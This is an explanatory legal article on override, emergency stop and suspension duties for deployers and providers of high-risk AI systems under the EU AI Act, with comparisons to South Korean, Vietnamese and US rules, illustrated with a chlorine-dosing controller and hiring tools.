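# Human override and emergency stop duties for operators of high-risk AI systems

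## What it means to override, stop or suspend an AI system

Human override and emergency stop duties are legal rules that keep people in control of automated systems whose failure could harm someone. Some require an organisation that uses an AI system to have people available who can correct or halt it. Others require the organisation to stop using the system once there is reason to think it is dangerous. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, contains both kinds of duty. Aviation, medicine and factory machinery have had comparable rules for much longer. All of these rules depend on a few ordinary words, such as "override", "stop" and "suspend", which refer to quite different acts.

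### Four ways to intervene

A water utility might use an AI controller to chlorinate drinking water. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much can make people ill. Every few minutes, the controller reads sensors along the pipes, predicts how much chlorine the water will need and sets the dosing pump. One night, a sensor drifts and starts showing less chlorine than the water contains. The controller raises the dose, then raises it again a few minutes later. A technician in the control room sees the dose climbing.

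The technician might disregard the output by not acting on it. This takes only as long as deciding to do so, and the controller keeps producing a new figure every few minutes. But disregarding the output works only in a plant where the controller gives advice and a person sets the pump. Where the controller runs the pump itself, the extra chlorine is already in the water by the time anyone reads the figure, so the technician has to do more than disregard it.

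To override the controller is to replace or reverse one of its outputs or actions while it keeps running. Here the technician types in the correct dose by hand, which takes seconds, although working out that the fault is in the sensor and not the water may take much longer. The pump now follows the manual figure, but the controller is still reading the faulty sensor and will calculate another excessive dose at its next cycle. Whether that dose reaches the pump depends on whether the manual setting is designed to hold until someone releases it or to lapse after one cycle. Overrides also work better on the next action than on the last one. The technician can correct the coming dose at once, but the over-chlorinated water already in the pipe needs flushing or diluting, and some of it may have reached people's taps.

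A stop interrupts the running system at once, by a button or a similar procedure. The technician on the spot performs it within seconds, usually without asking anyone, and the controller ceases to set doses. Water still flows to the town and still needs chlorine, so the plant needs a fallback, which is the person, procedure or simpler system that takes over after a stop. Here it could be the technician with a test kit, or perhaps a timer that holds the pump at a fixed dose. If the button cut the power to the pump as well as to the controller, the water would go from having too much chlorine to having none. Because switching a system off can itself cause harm, engineers and lawmakers speak of bringing it to a safe state, a condition in which the halted system and whatever depended on it do no further harm.

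Suspension is an organisation's decision to take a system out of use until someone has examined the danger. A technician would rarely make this decision alone. A plant manager or head of operations makes it, probably after calling the supplier, and it is more likely to take hours than seconds. A suspension also covers more than a stop. If the utility runs the same controller at six plants, pressing the stop button at one leaves the other five running with the same weakness, while suspending the system takes it out of use at all six. The utility then has to rely on its fallback for weeks instead of one night, with extra shifts to staff it.

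If the technician has already stopped the controller, suspending the system in practice means keeping it off until someone has found the cause. If the danger is not immediate, the utility can suspend the system without an emergency stop by waiting for a quiet hour and then switching the pump to manual dosing.

### The parties

The company that developed the controller and sells it under its own name is the provider. The utility is the deployer, which *Article 3* of the AI Act defines as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. The technician is the overseer, the person the deployer assigns to watch the system and intervene. The Act has no single noun for this role and calls the people who hold it the natural persons in charge of human oversight. The market surveillance authority is the national body that supervises AI systems on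 the market, much as it would other regulated products, and to which deployers report dangerous systems.

"Deployer" is a more precise term for the utility than "operator" or "user", because it refers to the organisation that chose to put the system to work and can choose to stop. In everyday speech the utility "operates" the controller, but the Act's definition of "operator" covers the provider, product manufacturer, importer and distributor as well as the deployer. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of these definitions, treats "operator" as a collective concept. A duty on "operators" in that sense would fall on almost everyone in the supply chain, including companies with no involvement in the control room. The technician is the controller's "user" in everyday speech, but that word could also mean the utility or, for other systems, a member of the public.

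One organisation can be both provider and deployer, as when a utility commissions its own controller and puts it into service under its own name. A deployer can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose. For example, a utility might buy a pump-scheduling tool that its maker sells only for saving electricity, then use it to keep chlorine within its limits. If the new purpose makes the tool high-risk, the utility takes on the provider's duties, including ensuring that the tool has a workable means of stopping.

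Parties other than the deployer can also intervene. The Act uses "recall" for any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after deployers have received it. A recall could leave a utility that has noticed nothing wrong needing a fallback at a time it did not choose.

### What makes a system high-risk

A high-risk AI system is one that a law places under strict duties because of the harm it could do. Under the AI Act, this classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. It depends little on how technically sophisticated the system is. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can fall into the category. The first covers AI that is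 itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the law already requires an outside body to assess that product. The second is a closed list of uses in eight areas, including critical infrastructure, employment, education and law enforcement.

Water supply is on the list, but only for safety components. A safety component is a part meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. An example from the European Commission is an AI system that serves as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, added that a system has no safety function if it serves only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience.

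*Recital 55*, the explanatory passage on infrastructure, describes these components as systems that protect the infrastructure or people but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". For example, pipes carry water whether or not the pressure monitor is on. Stopping the monitor therefore leaves the hazard in place and removes a protection against it, whereas pressing the stop button on a saw halts the hazard itself.

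It is less certain whether the chlorine controller would count as a safety component. Its failure could endanger people, which is one half of the definition, but in its non-binding draft guidelines the European Commission reads the term more narrowly for infrastructure. It excludes systems that only optimise cost or efficiency, and it considers whether a system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Excess chlorine threatens the people who drink the water more than it threatens the pipes. The Commission may not intend the test to be as strict as it sounds, because its own examples include a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. It would also limit the category to utilities that a member state has formally identified as critical under a separate directive on essential services. On that reading, a small waterworks that had not been identified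 as critical could run the same controller outside the high-risk rules.

The 2026 amendment took machinery and its AI safety components out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, according to Ståhl and Romani (2026) in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. Factory robots, a more familiar physical example, are therefore no longer directly covered by those rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the EU's machinery law instead.

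Hiring tools are high-risk because they can damage people's livelihoods and their right to equal treatment. The European Commission's page *Employment* describes a tool that compares CVs with a job description, scores the candidates and shows recruiters a shortlist, such as the top five. Recruiters can override the tool, but the Commission still classes it as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision and could disadvantage candidates of one sex or candidates with disabilities. Software that only schedules interviews or sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database is not high-risk, because it does not materially influence who gets the job.

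The Commission's draft states explicitly that a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person is free to override it. The law requires human oversight once a system is classified as high-risk, so a provider cannot avoid the classification by adding a step at which a person clicks "approve".

An employer can easily switch off a hiring tool and leave the applications waiting until a recruiter reads them, but it is harder to notice that something is wrong. Suppose the tool has been ranking women slightly too low for an engineering post. Each ranking looks plausible by itself, and a recruiter who overrides one helps only one candidate. The pattern appears only when someone compares several hundred rankings, perhaps weeks later, and by then the employer has sent out the rejections. Stopping the tool prevents further unfair rankings but leaves the earlier ones in force, so the employer has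 to reopen past decisions to undo the harm.

Stopping a system that carries out its own decisions also does not by itself undo the decisions it has already made. In another of the Commission's employment examples, an online tutoring platform's software suspends a tutor's account for a month if the tutor's score stays below four out of five for three weeks. Halting the software does not by itself reopen the suspended accounts. A few seconds seldom matter for systems like these, and the important acts are suspending the system and reversing its earlier outputs. In the water plant, however, the first few minutes may affect how many people drink the water.

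### Being able to stop and having to stop

The AI Act imposes both a capability duty, to make intervention possible, and an action duty, to actually intervene. Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems that let overseers disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system in a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it may present a risk even when used according to the instructions. These provisions begin to apply on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

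An operator can breach either duty while complying with the other. A plant whose chlorine controller has no manual setting and no stop procedure breaches the capability duty from the controller's first day in service, even if the controller doses perfectly for ten years. Another plant might have a manual setting, a clearly marked button and a trained technician with permission to press it. If its managers learn on Monday that the controller is overdosing and leave it running until Friday, the plant has met the capability duty but failed to act.

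The two duties also require different evidence. An inspector can check a capability in advance by trying the stop button, reading the staff rota and asking the night technician what happens after a stop. To judge whether a deployer acted when it should have, the inspector needs to know what people in the organisation knew and when, which usually means logs, messages and witnesses.

The power to stop a system and the duty to stop it may fall on different people. Under the AI Act, the provider builds the means of intervening, the deployer assigns competent people with the authority to use them, and the duty to suspend rests on the deployer as an organisation. Article 14 lets the technician press the stop button but does not require it. Whether a technician who sees the dose rising must press the button depends on other sources, such as the provider's instructions for use, the utility's own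 procedures and the law on water safety.

Operators may not press a stop button even when it works. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A technician with this bias might see the chlorine dose rising and assume that the system was responding correctly to contamination the sensors had detected upstream.

An action duty also needs a trigger, the fact or degree of suspicion at which the duty begins. If the utility must act on one odd reading, it will make more false stops, halting a controller that was working safely. If it may wait for proof, it will make more missed stops, leaving a dangerous controller running. At the water plant, a false stop means a night of manual dosing, provided the fallback works, while a missed stop could make a town ill. For the employer, a false stop slows hiring, while a missed stop means more applicants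 lose out on a job because the tool ranked them wrongly.

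## What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

One sentence in Article 26 of the AI Act states when a deployer must suspend a high-risk system. The deployer's duty under that sentence depends on what the provider has already built and documented, so it is easiest to understand by starting at the design stage.

### From the provider's design to the control room

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to let overseers override it, stop it, and decide not to use it in a particular situation. In the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify all of these powers. The maker of a chlorine controller probably needs to supply a dedicated stop control, while the maker of a hiring tool might comply by letting recruiters close the program in the ordinary way.

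The provider can build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the water plant, the provider might include a manual mode in the software, or it might tell the utility to fit a hand-operated valve and keep a trained person on every shift. *Recital 73*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's edition of the Act, describes two further aims for these measures, where appropriate: limits that the system cannot override, and mechanisms that help an overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". A controller that could raise its own maximum dose would fall short of the first aim even if its stop button worked. A recital creates no duties, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles.

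Article 13 requires the provider's instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, the system's expected accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may become dangerous. Article 26 obliges deployers to use the system according to those instructions. If the instructions call for a hand-operated valve and a utility never fits one, the utility is in breach even if nobody ever needs the valve. Article 26 lets the utility organise its own staff and resources to carry out the provider's measures, including who works which shift, but it must still have an overseer.

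Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This standard is stricter than the Act's general rule on staff training, which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) softened. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Omnibus did not change Article 26, so a utility cannot rely on the softer rule for the night technician who oversees the controller.

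The deployer must also monitor the system according to its instructions and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The utility owns the sensors at the water plant, so a sensor that has drifted for weeks could put the utility in breach of this duty as well as create a danger.

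Article 14 imposes a capability duty, under which overseers "are enabled" to intervene, whereas Article 26(5) imposes an action duty, under which deployers "shall suspend" use. Once the conditions in Article 26(5) hold, deployers have no discretion.

### The suspension sentence

A deployer must suspend a high-risk system and inform others if it has reason to think that the system could be dangerous even when used correctly. The exact scope of this duty depends on the legal wording.

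A deployer must suspend use of a high-risk system once it has "reason to consider" that there is a danger. In the next sentence of Article 26, the duty to report a serious incident begins when deployers "have identified" one, which suggests that the suspension duty begins earlier and on weaker evidence, though how much weaker is an open question. It is also unclear whether a deployer "has" a reason that only its most junior employee knows about. If the night technician has seen three unexplained overdoses and the manager has seen none, the utility would have difficulty arguing that it knew nothing, because Article 26 makes it responsible for monitoring the system.

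The duty to suspend applies only when the danger arises from use "in accordance with the instructions", so it is aimed at defects in the system rather than mistakes by the people running it. The instructions therefore both guide the utility's use of the controller and determine which dangers oblige the utility to suspend it.

"May result" means that possible harm is enough, so the utility does not have to wait until somebody falls ill or prove that the controller caused the excess chlorine. But the possibility must be that the system presents a "risk", which Article 79(1) defines by drawing on Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products already on the market.

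Under that product law, a product presents a risk if it could harm health, safety or certain other public interests "to a degree which goes beyond that considered reasonable and acceptable" in relation to its intended purpose, or under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. Every chlorine controller sometimes gets the dose slightly wrong, and small errors do not make it a risk in this sense. The utility can compare the errors with the accuracy figures in the provider's instructions. If the provider promises doses within 5 per cent of the target and the logs show errors of 30 per cent several times a week, the utility has good reason to think that the danger is no longer acceptable.

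Article 79 also narrows the definition of risk it borrows from product law, which covers harm to the environment among other interests. For AI systems, only risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights count. Suppose the utility flushes over-chlorinated water into a river and kills the fish, but nobody's drinking water is affected. The utility would have to report this, because the Act counts serious environmental harm as a serious incident. But the Act's duty to suspend use would not require the utility to take the controller out of use unless the same fault could endanger people, though environmental law might.

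The duty applies to hiring tools only because it refers to fundamental rights, since a biased ranking injures nobody physically. An employer that finds its tool ranks women too low has reason to consider that the tool threatens women's right to equal treatment. The employer would then have to suspend the tool, not just correct the rankings it had noticed.

In Article 26, "without undue delay" grammatically applies to the duty to inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The duty to suspend use follows a second "shall" and has no time limit of its own. By contrast, the same article requires police who use facial recognition to search recorded footage for a suspect to stop "with immediate effect" if the competent authority refuses permission. This difference could mean that other deployers have some time to arrange a suspension, but a court could equally decide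 that a duty with no stated grace period applies at once. A reading between the two, in which the time allowed depends on how quickly harm could occur and how long a safe changeover takes, fits the rule's purpose better.

Article 26 does not say when the suspension ends. The sensible reading is that the deployer may resume use once it no longer has reason to consider the system dangerous, for example after the provider has found and corrected the fault. Article 20 requires a provider that learns of such a risk to investigate the causes immediately, where applicable together with the deployer that reported it. Article 26 does not require the authority's permission to resume use, but the authority can impose its own restrictions under Article 79.

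### Applying the sentence to hard cases

The duty to suspend a system and report the danger does not clearly apply when the danger comes from use outside the instructions. Suppose the instructions for a water utility's dosing controller exclude water that is cloudy after heavy rain, and the utility runs it through a storm anyway, causing overdoses. The utility must stop using the controller in those conditions, because that use breaches the separate duty to follow the instructions. But it may not have to suspend the controller in ordinary weather or warn the provider and the authority, so other deployers who might make the same mistake may not learn of the danger. If the storm exposes a flaw that could also appear in clear water, the danger extends to correct use, and the duty to suspend and report applies.

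A single bad output usually calls for an override. If a hiring tool gives a strong candidate a low score because it misread a badly scanned CV, the recruiter can correct the score and keep using the tool. The suspension duty concerns a risk presented by the system, so the useful test is whether the bad output suggests that later ones could be bad too. A single unexplained dose far above the safe limit might be reason enough to suspend a chlorine controller, because the next dose could be just as bad and reach thousands of people. One odd ranking among several hundred plausible ones probably would not justify suspension, though it might be a reason to check the others.

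Sometimes a malfunction leaves no time to inform anyone. Article 26 lists informing before suspending, but it joins them with "and" and does not require that order. For serious incidents, by contrast, the deployer must inform "first the provider, and then" the others. The technician can therefore stop the dosing first and make the calls later. The power to do so comes from Article 14 and the authority the utility has given its overseer. The utility must then decide whether to turn the brief emergency stop into a suspension at all six plants.

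The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that denies people loans as a high-risk use. Under Article 26, a bank using such a system meets "the monitoring obligation" if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. The more convincing reading is that this exception doesn't cover the duties to inform and to suspend, because "monitor", "inform" and "suspend" are separate verbs in the text and the exception names only monitoring. A bank might still argue that its governance rules replace all three duties, since they appear in the same subparagraph. On the narrower reading, a bank may use its existing controls to look for faulty credit scores, but it must suspend the scoring system on the same grounds as any other deployer.

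Article 26(5) contains no exception for essential services. An ambulance service that uses AI to rank emergency calls must suspend the system if correct use may endanger callers, even though calls keep coming. The duty applies only to the AI system, so dispatchers can go on ranking calls by hand. But if the service no longer has enough trained dispatchers, suspending the system could cause longer waits and perhaps more deaths than the fault itself.

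The text gives the ambulance service little guidance on that choice. Product law defines unreasonable risk by a system's intended purpose and conditions of use, not by the deployer's staffing problems. The service would therefore be on weaker ground arguing that a flawed system is acceptable because it still outperforms the fallback than arguing about timing. Since Article 26 sets no explicit deadline for the suspension, the service could reasonably run the system for another hour while extra dispatchers arrive, with someone checking every ranking, but it could hardly justify another month. In practice, the duty to suspend requires an essential service to keep a fallback ready, although Article 26(5) does not mention one.

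### Reporting serious incidents

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the definition, which covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The sentence on serious incidents does not itself require a suspension, but most such incidents will give the deployer reason to consider the system dangerous, which triggers the suspension duty.

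The provider then has to report to the authorities in the country where the incident occurred. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Kind of incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious incidents in general | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

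The reporting deadlines in Article 73 are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer with the necessary adjustments, so a utility whose supplier has gone out of business would have to report the incident itself.

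Article 73 also affects what happens after a stop. The provider must investigate without delay, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. Retraining the chlorine controller overnight and switching it back on might destroy evidence, though halting it would not necessarily do so. A deployer that has taken over the reporting would be wise to assume the same restriction applies to it. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notification.

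Some sectors already have reporting rules, and the Act tries to avoid duplicating them. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the Commission proposes that in critical infrastructure covered by the EU's NIS-2 cybersecurity directive, Article 73 should apply only to violations of fundamental rights. Other incidents would go through the sector's own channels. It is unclear how this would work for the water plant, because the Article 73 exception depends on whether the provider is subject to equivalent rules, and a software company that sells a controller to a utility might not be. Medical devices have a similar exception. A hospital or a utility may therefore need to know two reporting systems before an incident happens.

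The threshold for reporting incidents is also uncertain. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) raised the problem of how authorities and companies could assess it uniformly. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025, but the Commission still listed that guidance among its tasks for 2026.

### Two people for a biometric match

For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, Article 14 also bars the deployer from taking any action or decision based on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. At a stadium that compares visitors' faces with a list of banned fans, one guard's confirmation would not be enough to turn someone away.

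An override stops something that would otherwise take effect, such as a chlorine dose, whereas a biometric match has no effect until two people approve it. If one of them is unsure or absent, nothing happens to the person on camera. The two-person rule therefore protects people even from an inattentive overseer, provided the other one checks the match. It gives less protection if the second person simply repeats the first person's judgement.

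Recital 73 is meant to keep the burden low. The two people who confirm a match may come from different organisations, one of them may be the person operating the system, and an automatic record of their separate confirmations in the logs could be sufficient. A large exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can have especially severe consequences. The rule does not apply in these fields if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The rest of Article 14 still applies there, and Article 26 forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a facial match from recorded footage.

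### Fines

A deployer that breaches Article 26, for example by failing to suspend a dangerous system, can be fined under Article 99. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, the maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. The same maximum applies to providers that breach their own duties, which include supplying the means to stop the system.

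The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million risks a fine of at most €600,000. The Omnibus extended this treatment to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category. The maximum fine for one with a turnover of €100 million is now €3 million, down from €15 million. Each member state decides whether and how much its public authorities can be fined, so an ambulance service might risk a large fine in one country and none in another.

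When deciding on a penalty, authorities must consider several factors that bear on the decision to stop a system. These include how long the breach lasted, how many people it affected, whether it was intentional or negligent, whether the deployer reported it and tried to limit the harm, and any financial gains or avoided losses. A utility that kept a faulty controller running for a week to save on overtime would be in a worse position than one that misread the logs and so did not suspend the controller until late on the first day. There is no separate penalty for suspending a system that turns out to have been safe, but the deployer bears the cost of that mistake.

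National authorities will supervise most deployers. The Omnibus gives the European Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for certain systems built on general-purpose AI models, but this covers deployers only if they also provide the system or belong to the same corporate group as the provider. The AI Office could therefore supervise an AI company that used a hiring tool built on its own model. To enforce corrective action, the AI Office can impose daily payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, which give the company more reason to comply quickly than a single fine would.

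### When the duties begin, and which systems they miss

The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The regulation changed the dates and scope of the duties but not the wording of Articles 13, 14, 26, 73 and 79.

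| System | Position after the Omnibus |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring or safety components in water supply | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Duties apply from 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery, where it is high-risk because of the machine | Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly; AI safeguards in machinery law must apply by 2 August 2028 |
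| Older systems with no significant design change | The Act's high-risk duties generally do not apply |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | Providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The postponement of part of the Act does not cover the reporting duty in Article 73. But it does cover the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the duty appears to have little practical effect before the new dates.

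The exemption for older systems covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, and depends on when the provider first sold that type and model in the EU. If a provider sells the first unit of a high-risk controller in November 2027 and a private utility buys an identical one in 2029, the utility would have no duty under Article 26 to assign an overseer or suspend the controller, as long as the design has not changed significantly. The utility's obligations would come from other law, such as the rules on drinking water. Providers that update their software often may lose the exemption sooner, depending on how authorities interpret "significant change".

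Besides changing the date, the Omnibus changed which of the Act's duties will apply to machinery. The European Commission must now add safeguards to the EU's machinery law that reflect the Act's design rules, including Article 14, and several provider duties such as incident reporting. These safeguards do not have to reflect Article 26. A manufacturer of factory robots should therefore still have to provide human oversight of the AI, but the factory that uses the robot will not acquire the Act's duty to suspend it and will have to follow workplace safety law instead. An AI system that allocates tasks to the factory's workers remains covered, because the Act separately lists the management of workers as a high-risk use.

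For medical devices and other products that stayed under the Act, the Commission can limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where the products' own safety laws protect people at least as well. It could rely on medical device law in place of parts of Article 14, for example. It cannot use this power to limit Article 26, so a hospital will keep its duty to suspend a dangerous diagnostic system.

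### Vague wording and unfinished guidance

The European Commission planned to issue guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers in 2026, according to its list of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In May, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) still described them as "in the future". The Omnibus then added Article 26 by name to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines, but set no deadline for the guidelines on that article.

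The guidelines on deployers' obligations had apparently not appeared by late November 2026. That month, the Commission published a draft questionnaire for deployers that must assess a system's effect on people's rights before using it, as announced in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027. The questionnaire may help deployers foresee problems, but it concerns a different article of the Act and does not cover when to suspend a running system.

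In *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, submitted in April 2024 before the Act was final, Griesel and Matschak (2025) found it unclear how anyone could meet such intensive oversight requirements in a system designed to save money by making decisions on its own. Much of the saving disappears if a person has to understand and supervise the system closely, but it is hard to call loose supervision effective. The final wording, with its "as appropriate and proportionate", leaves providers and deployers to balance savings against effective oversight.

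There is a good case for leaving some of this open, because a single detailed rule would have to suit systems as different as a chlorine controller and a hiring tool. Griesel and Matschak trace the flexibility to the policy papers that preceded the Act. The Commission's expert group on AI saw human oversight as one safeguard among several, so intensive testing might make up for weaker supervision. The Commission's 2020 White Paper tied the choice of measures to a system's intended use and its possible effects on people. Griesel and Matschak add that the room for leniency is limited, because the strict rules cover these systems due to their high risk.

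The argument for flexibility is stronger for Article 14 than for the sentence on suspending use. A provider has months to decide which controls suit its product, and can test them and ask for advice. A deployer may have to decide overnight whether a few strange readings amount to "reason to consider" a risk. It could be fined if it waits too long, or face a costly interruption if it acts too soon. Worked examples from the Commission would help it decide without making the law more rigid. They would not bind the courts, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they would carry some weight, because the Omnibus requires member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account when they set and enforce their rules on penalties.

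## Stop and override duties in other AI laws

The EU requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system once it has reason to think that correct use may be dangerous. None of the measures described here from South Korea, Vietnam or the United States clearly repeats that rule. South Korea's AI law took effect on 22 January 2026, and its government has already issued detailed, non-binding guidelines on human supervision, while the European Commission has yet to explain how deployers should oversee a high-risk system. Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. In the United States, Montana's legislators removed a duty to be able to shut AI off before they passed their law, a California bill stalled, and a federal bill is still in committee.

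| Measure | Who bears the duty | Kind of duty | Trigger | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider and deployer | Capability for both; the deployer must also suspend use | Reason to consider that correct use may present a risk | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| South Korea's guidelines | Developer and AI-using business | Capability | Criteria that the developer designs | The law does, the guidelines do not |
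| Vietnam's AI law | Provider and deployer for capability; developer and provider for action | Both | For action, a serious incident, including one that only risks significant harm | Yes, though many older systems have until 2027 |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Deployer at a critical infrastructure facility | Neither; a risk management policy only | Deployment of a "critical" AI system | Yes |
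| California's SB 833 | State agencies | Approval before each action | Every action the system proposes | No, held in committee |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | The largest AI companies | Capability, and action if the government orders it | For an order, a "covered incident" that has occurred | No, in committee |

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI, its counterpart to high-risk AI, but gives little detail. Eichen's 2026 article for the privacy association IAPP explains how guidelines from the Ministry of Science and ICT add detail. The guidelines divide the work between the developer and the "AI-using business operator", a company that uses AI obtained from a developer to provide products or services. The developer should build error detection, diagnostic tools and an emergency stop. The AI-using business operator should keep the ability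 to pause, restart or disable the system, and its staff should have access to the override controls.

The mention of restarting is useful because staff who know they can bring a system back within minutes have less reason to hesitate before stopping it.

Under the guidelines, the developer also designs the criteria for when a person should intervene, and the AI-using business puts them into practice. The developer of a chlorine controller might specify that a technician must step in if the dose rises by more than a fifth within ten minutes. A technician can apply that threshold far more easily than the EU's "reason to consider". But the developer has a commercial interest in a product that rarely needs interrupting, and it cannot foresee the pipes and sensors of every plant. The guidelines address part of this problem by having AI-using businesses test the system where they will use it and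 look for risks specific to that setting.

An AI-using business that has not materially changed the system may adopt the developer's measures for risk management, explanation and user protection, but it must arrange human oversight itself. A hospital, for example, could not rely on the vendor's stop button if nobody on the ward had permission to press it.

It is less clear whether these duties reach the organisation running the machine. Drinking water production is one of ten high-impact fields listed in Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), a Korean law firm's summary of the draft rules. But a water utility sells water, not AI, so it might count as the developer's customer rather than as an AI-using business. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, criticises the ministry for creating this kind of problem. Parliament had followed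 the EU in protecting people affected by AI from both developers and deployers. Park argues that the ministry's implementing rules changed the law to protect "users", including downstream deployers, from their suppliers. Developers now have to protect sophisticated organisations that often control the system's day-to-day operation. Korea's presidential council on AI strategy has called for amendments to correct this.

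Penalties are light. The ministry can inspect companies and order corrections, but Eichen puts the maximum fine at 30 million won (about €20,000), and the ministry has promised a one-year grace period before it imposes any fines. According to Bae, Kim & Lee, ignoring a corrective order is one of the breaches that can lead to a fine. If a business had no way to pause its system, the ministry would therefore probably order it to add one before fining it.

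### Human review as a way out of the rules

Korean companies assess for themselves, before deployment, whether a system is high-impact. They check whether it operates in one of the listed fields and then whether it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. As Eichen describes the guidelines, a system generally falls outside the high-impact class if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision, but is more likely to fall inside if the person simply approves the output without substantive review.

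Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not take a tool out of the high-risk class. A company in the EU can leave the class by limiting what the tool does, while a company in Korea can do so either that way or by giving a person a larger role.

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications and its tool scores them all. A recruiter would need about 67 hours to spend ten minutes on each application, but only a little over three hours to glance at each score for 30 seconds and click "approve". Under the Korean rule, genuine review spares the employer the duties that come with high-impact AI. That gives the employer a reason to pay for the 67 hours, but also a reason to describe the three hours as genuine review. In the EU, the tool is high-risk however carefully recruiters review the applications, so an employer gains nothing by exaggerating what they do and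 gets no relief from the Act's duties by paying for careful reading.

The reasoning behind the Korean approach is sensible. If a person really decides every case, a bad output has no effect until that person accepts it, so disregarding it is enough and the company has less need of an emergency stop. This reasoning suits slow decisions about individuals much better than the chlorine controller, which sets a new dose every few minutes and leaves nobody time for a substantive review.

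Even for hiring, though, the EU's approach looks safer. A careful recruiter could read all 400 applications and still miss a slight bias against women. Finding it takes records and monitoring, which are among the duties that no longer apply when a Korean system leaves the high-impact class. Recruiters can also become less careful over time. If they start skimming after six months, the tool may become high-impact again without anyone having built the safeguards it would then need.

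The Korean guidelines limit the effect of human review in some fields. For example, the classification of medical devices depends on a separate law on digital medical products. For decisions about individuals, the classification also depends on whether life is at stake and whether the harm is recoverable. Companies in doubt can ask the ministry for confirmation, but its answer does not bind the courts.

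### Vietnam

The principles in Article 4 of Vietnam's AI law call for human oversight and a capacity to intervene in "all decisions and actions" of AI systems, whatever their level of risk (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, English translation). For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it and intervene, and requires deployers to preserve that capability while the system is in use. Article 14 does not mention a stop button or a safe state, and it leaves further detail to the government.

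After a serious incident, the duty to act falls mainly on the system's developers and providers, who must promptly take technical measures to fix, temporarily suspend or recall it, and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it promptly and cooperate in putting it right. The definition of a serious incident includes an event that only "poses a risk of causing significant harm", so a chlorine overdose that a technician flushed away before anyone drank the water could qualify.

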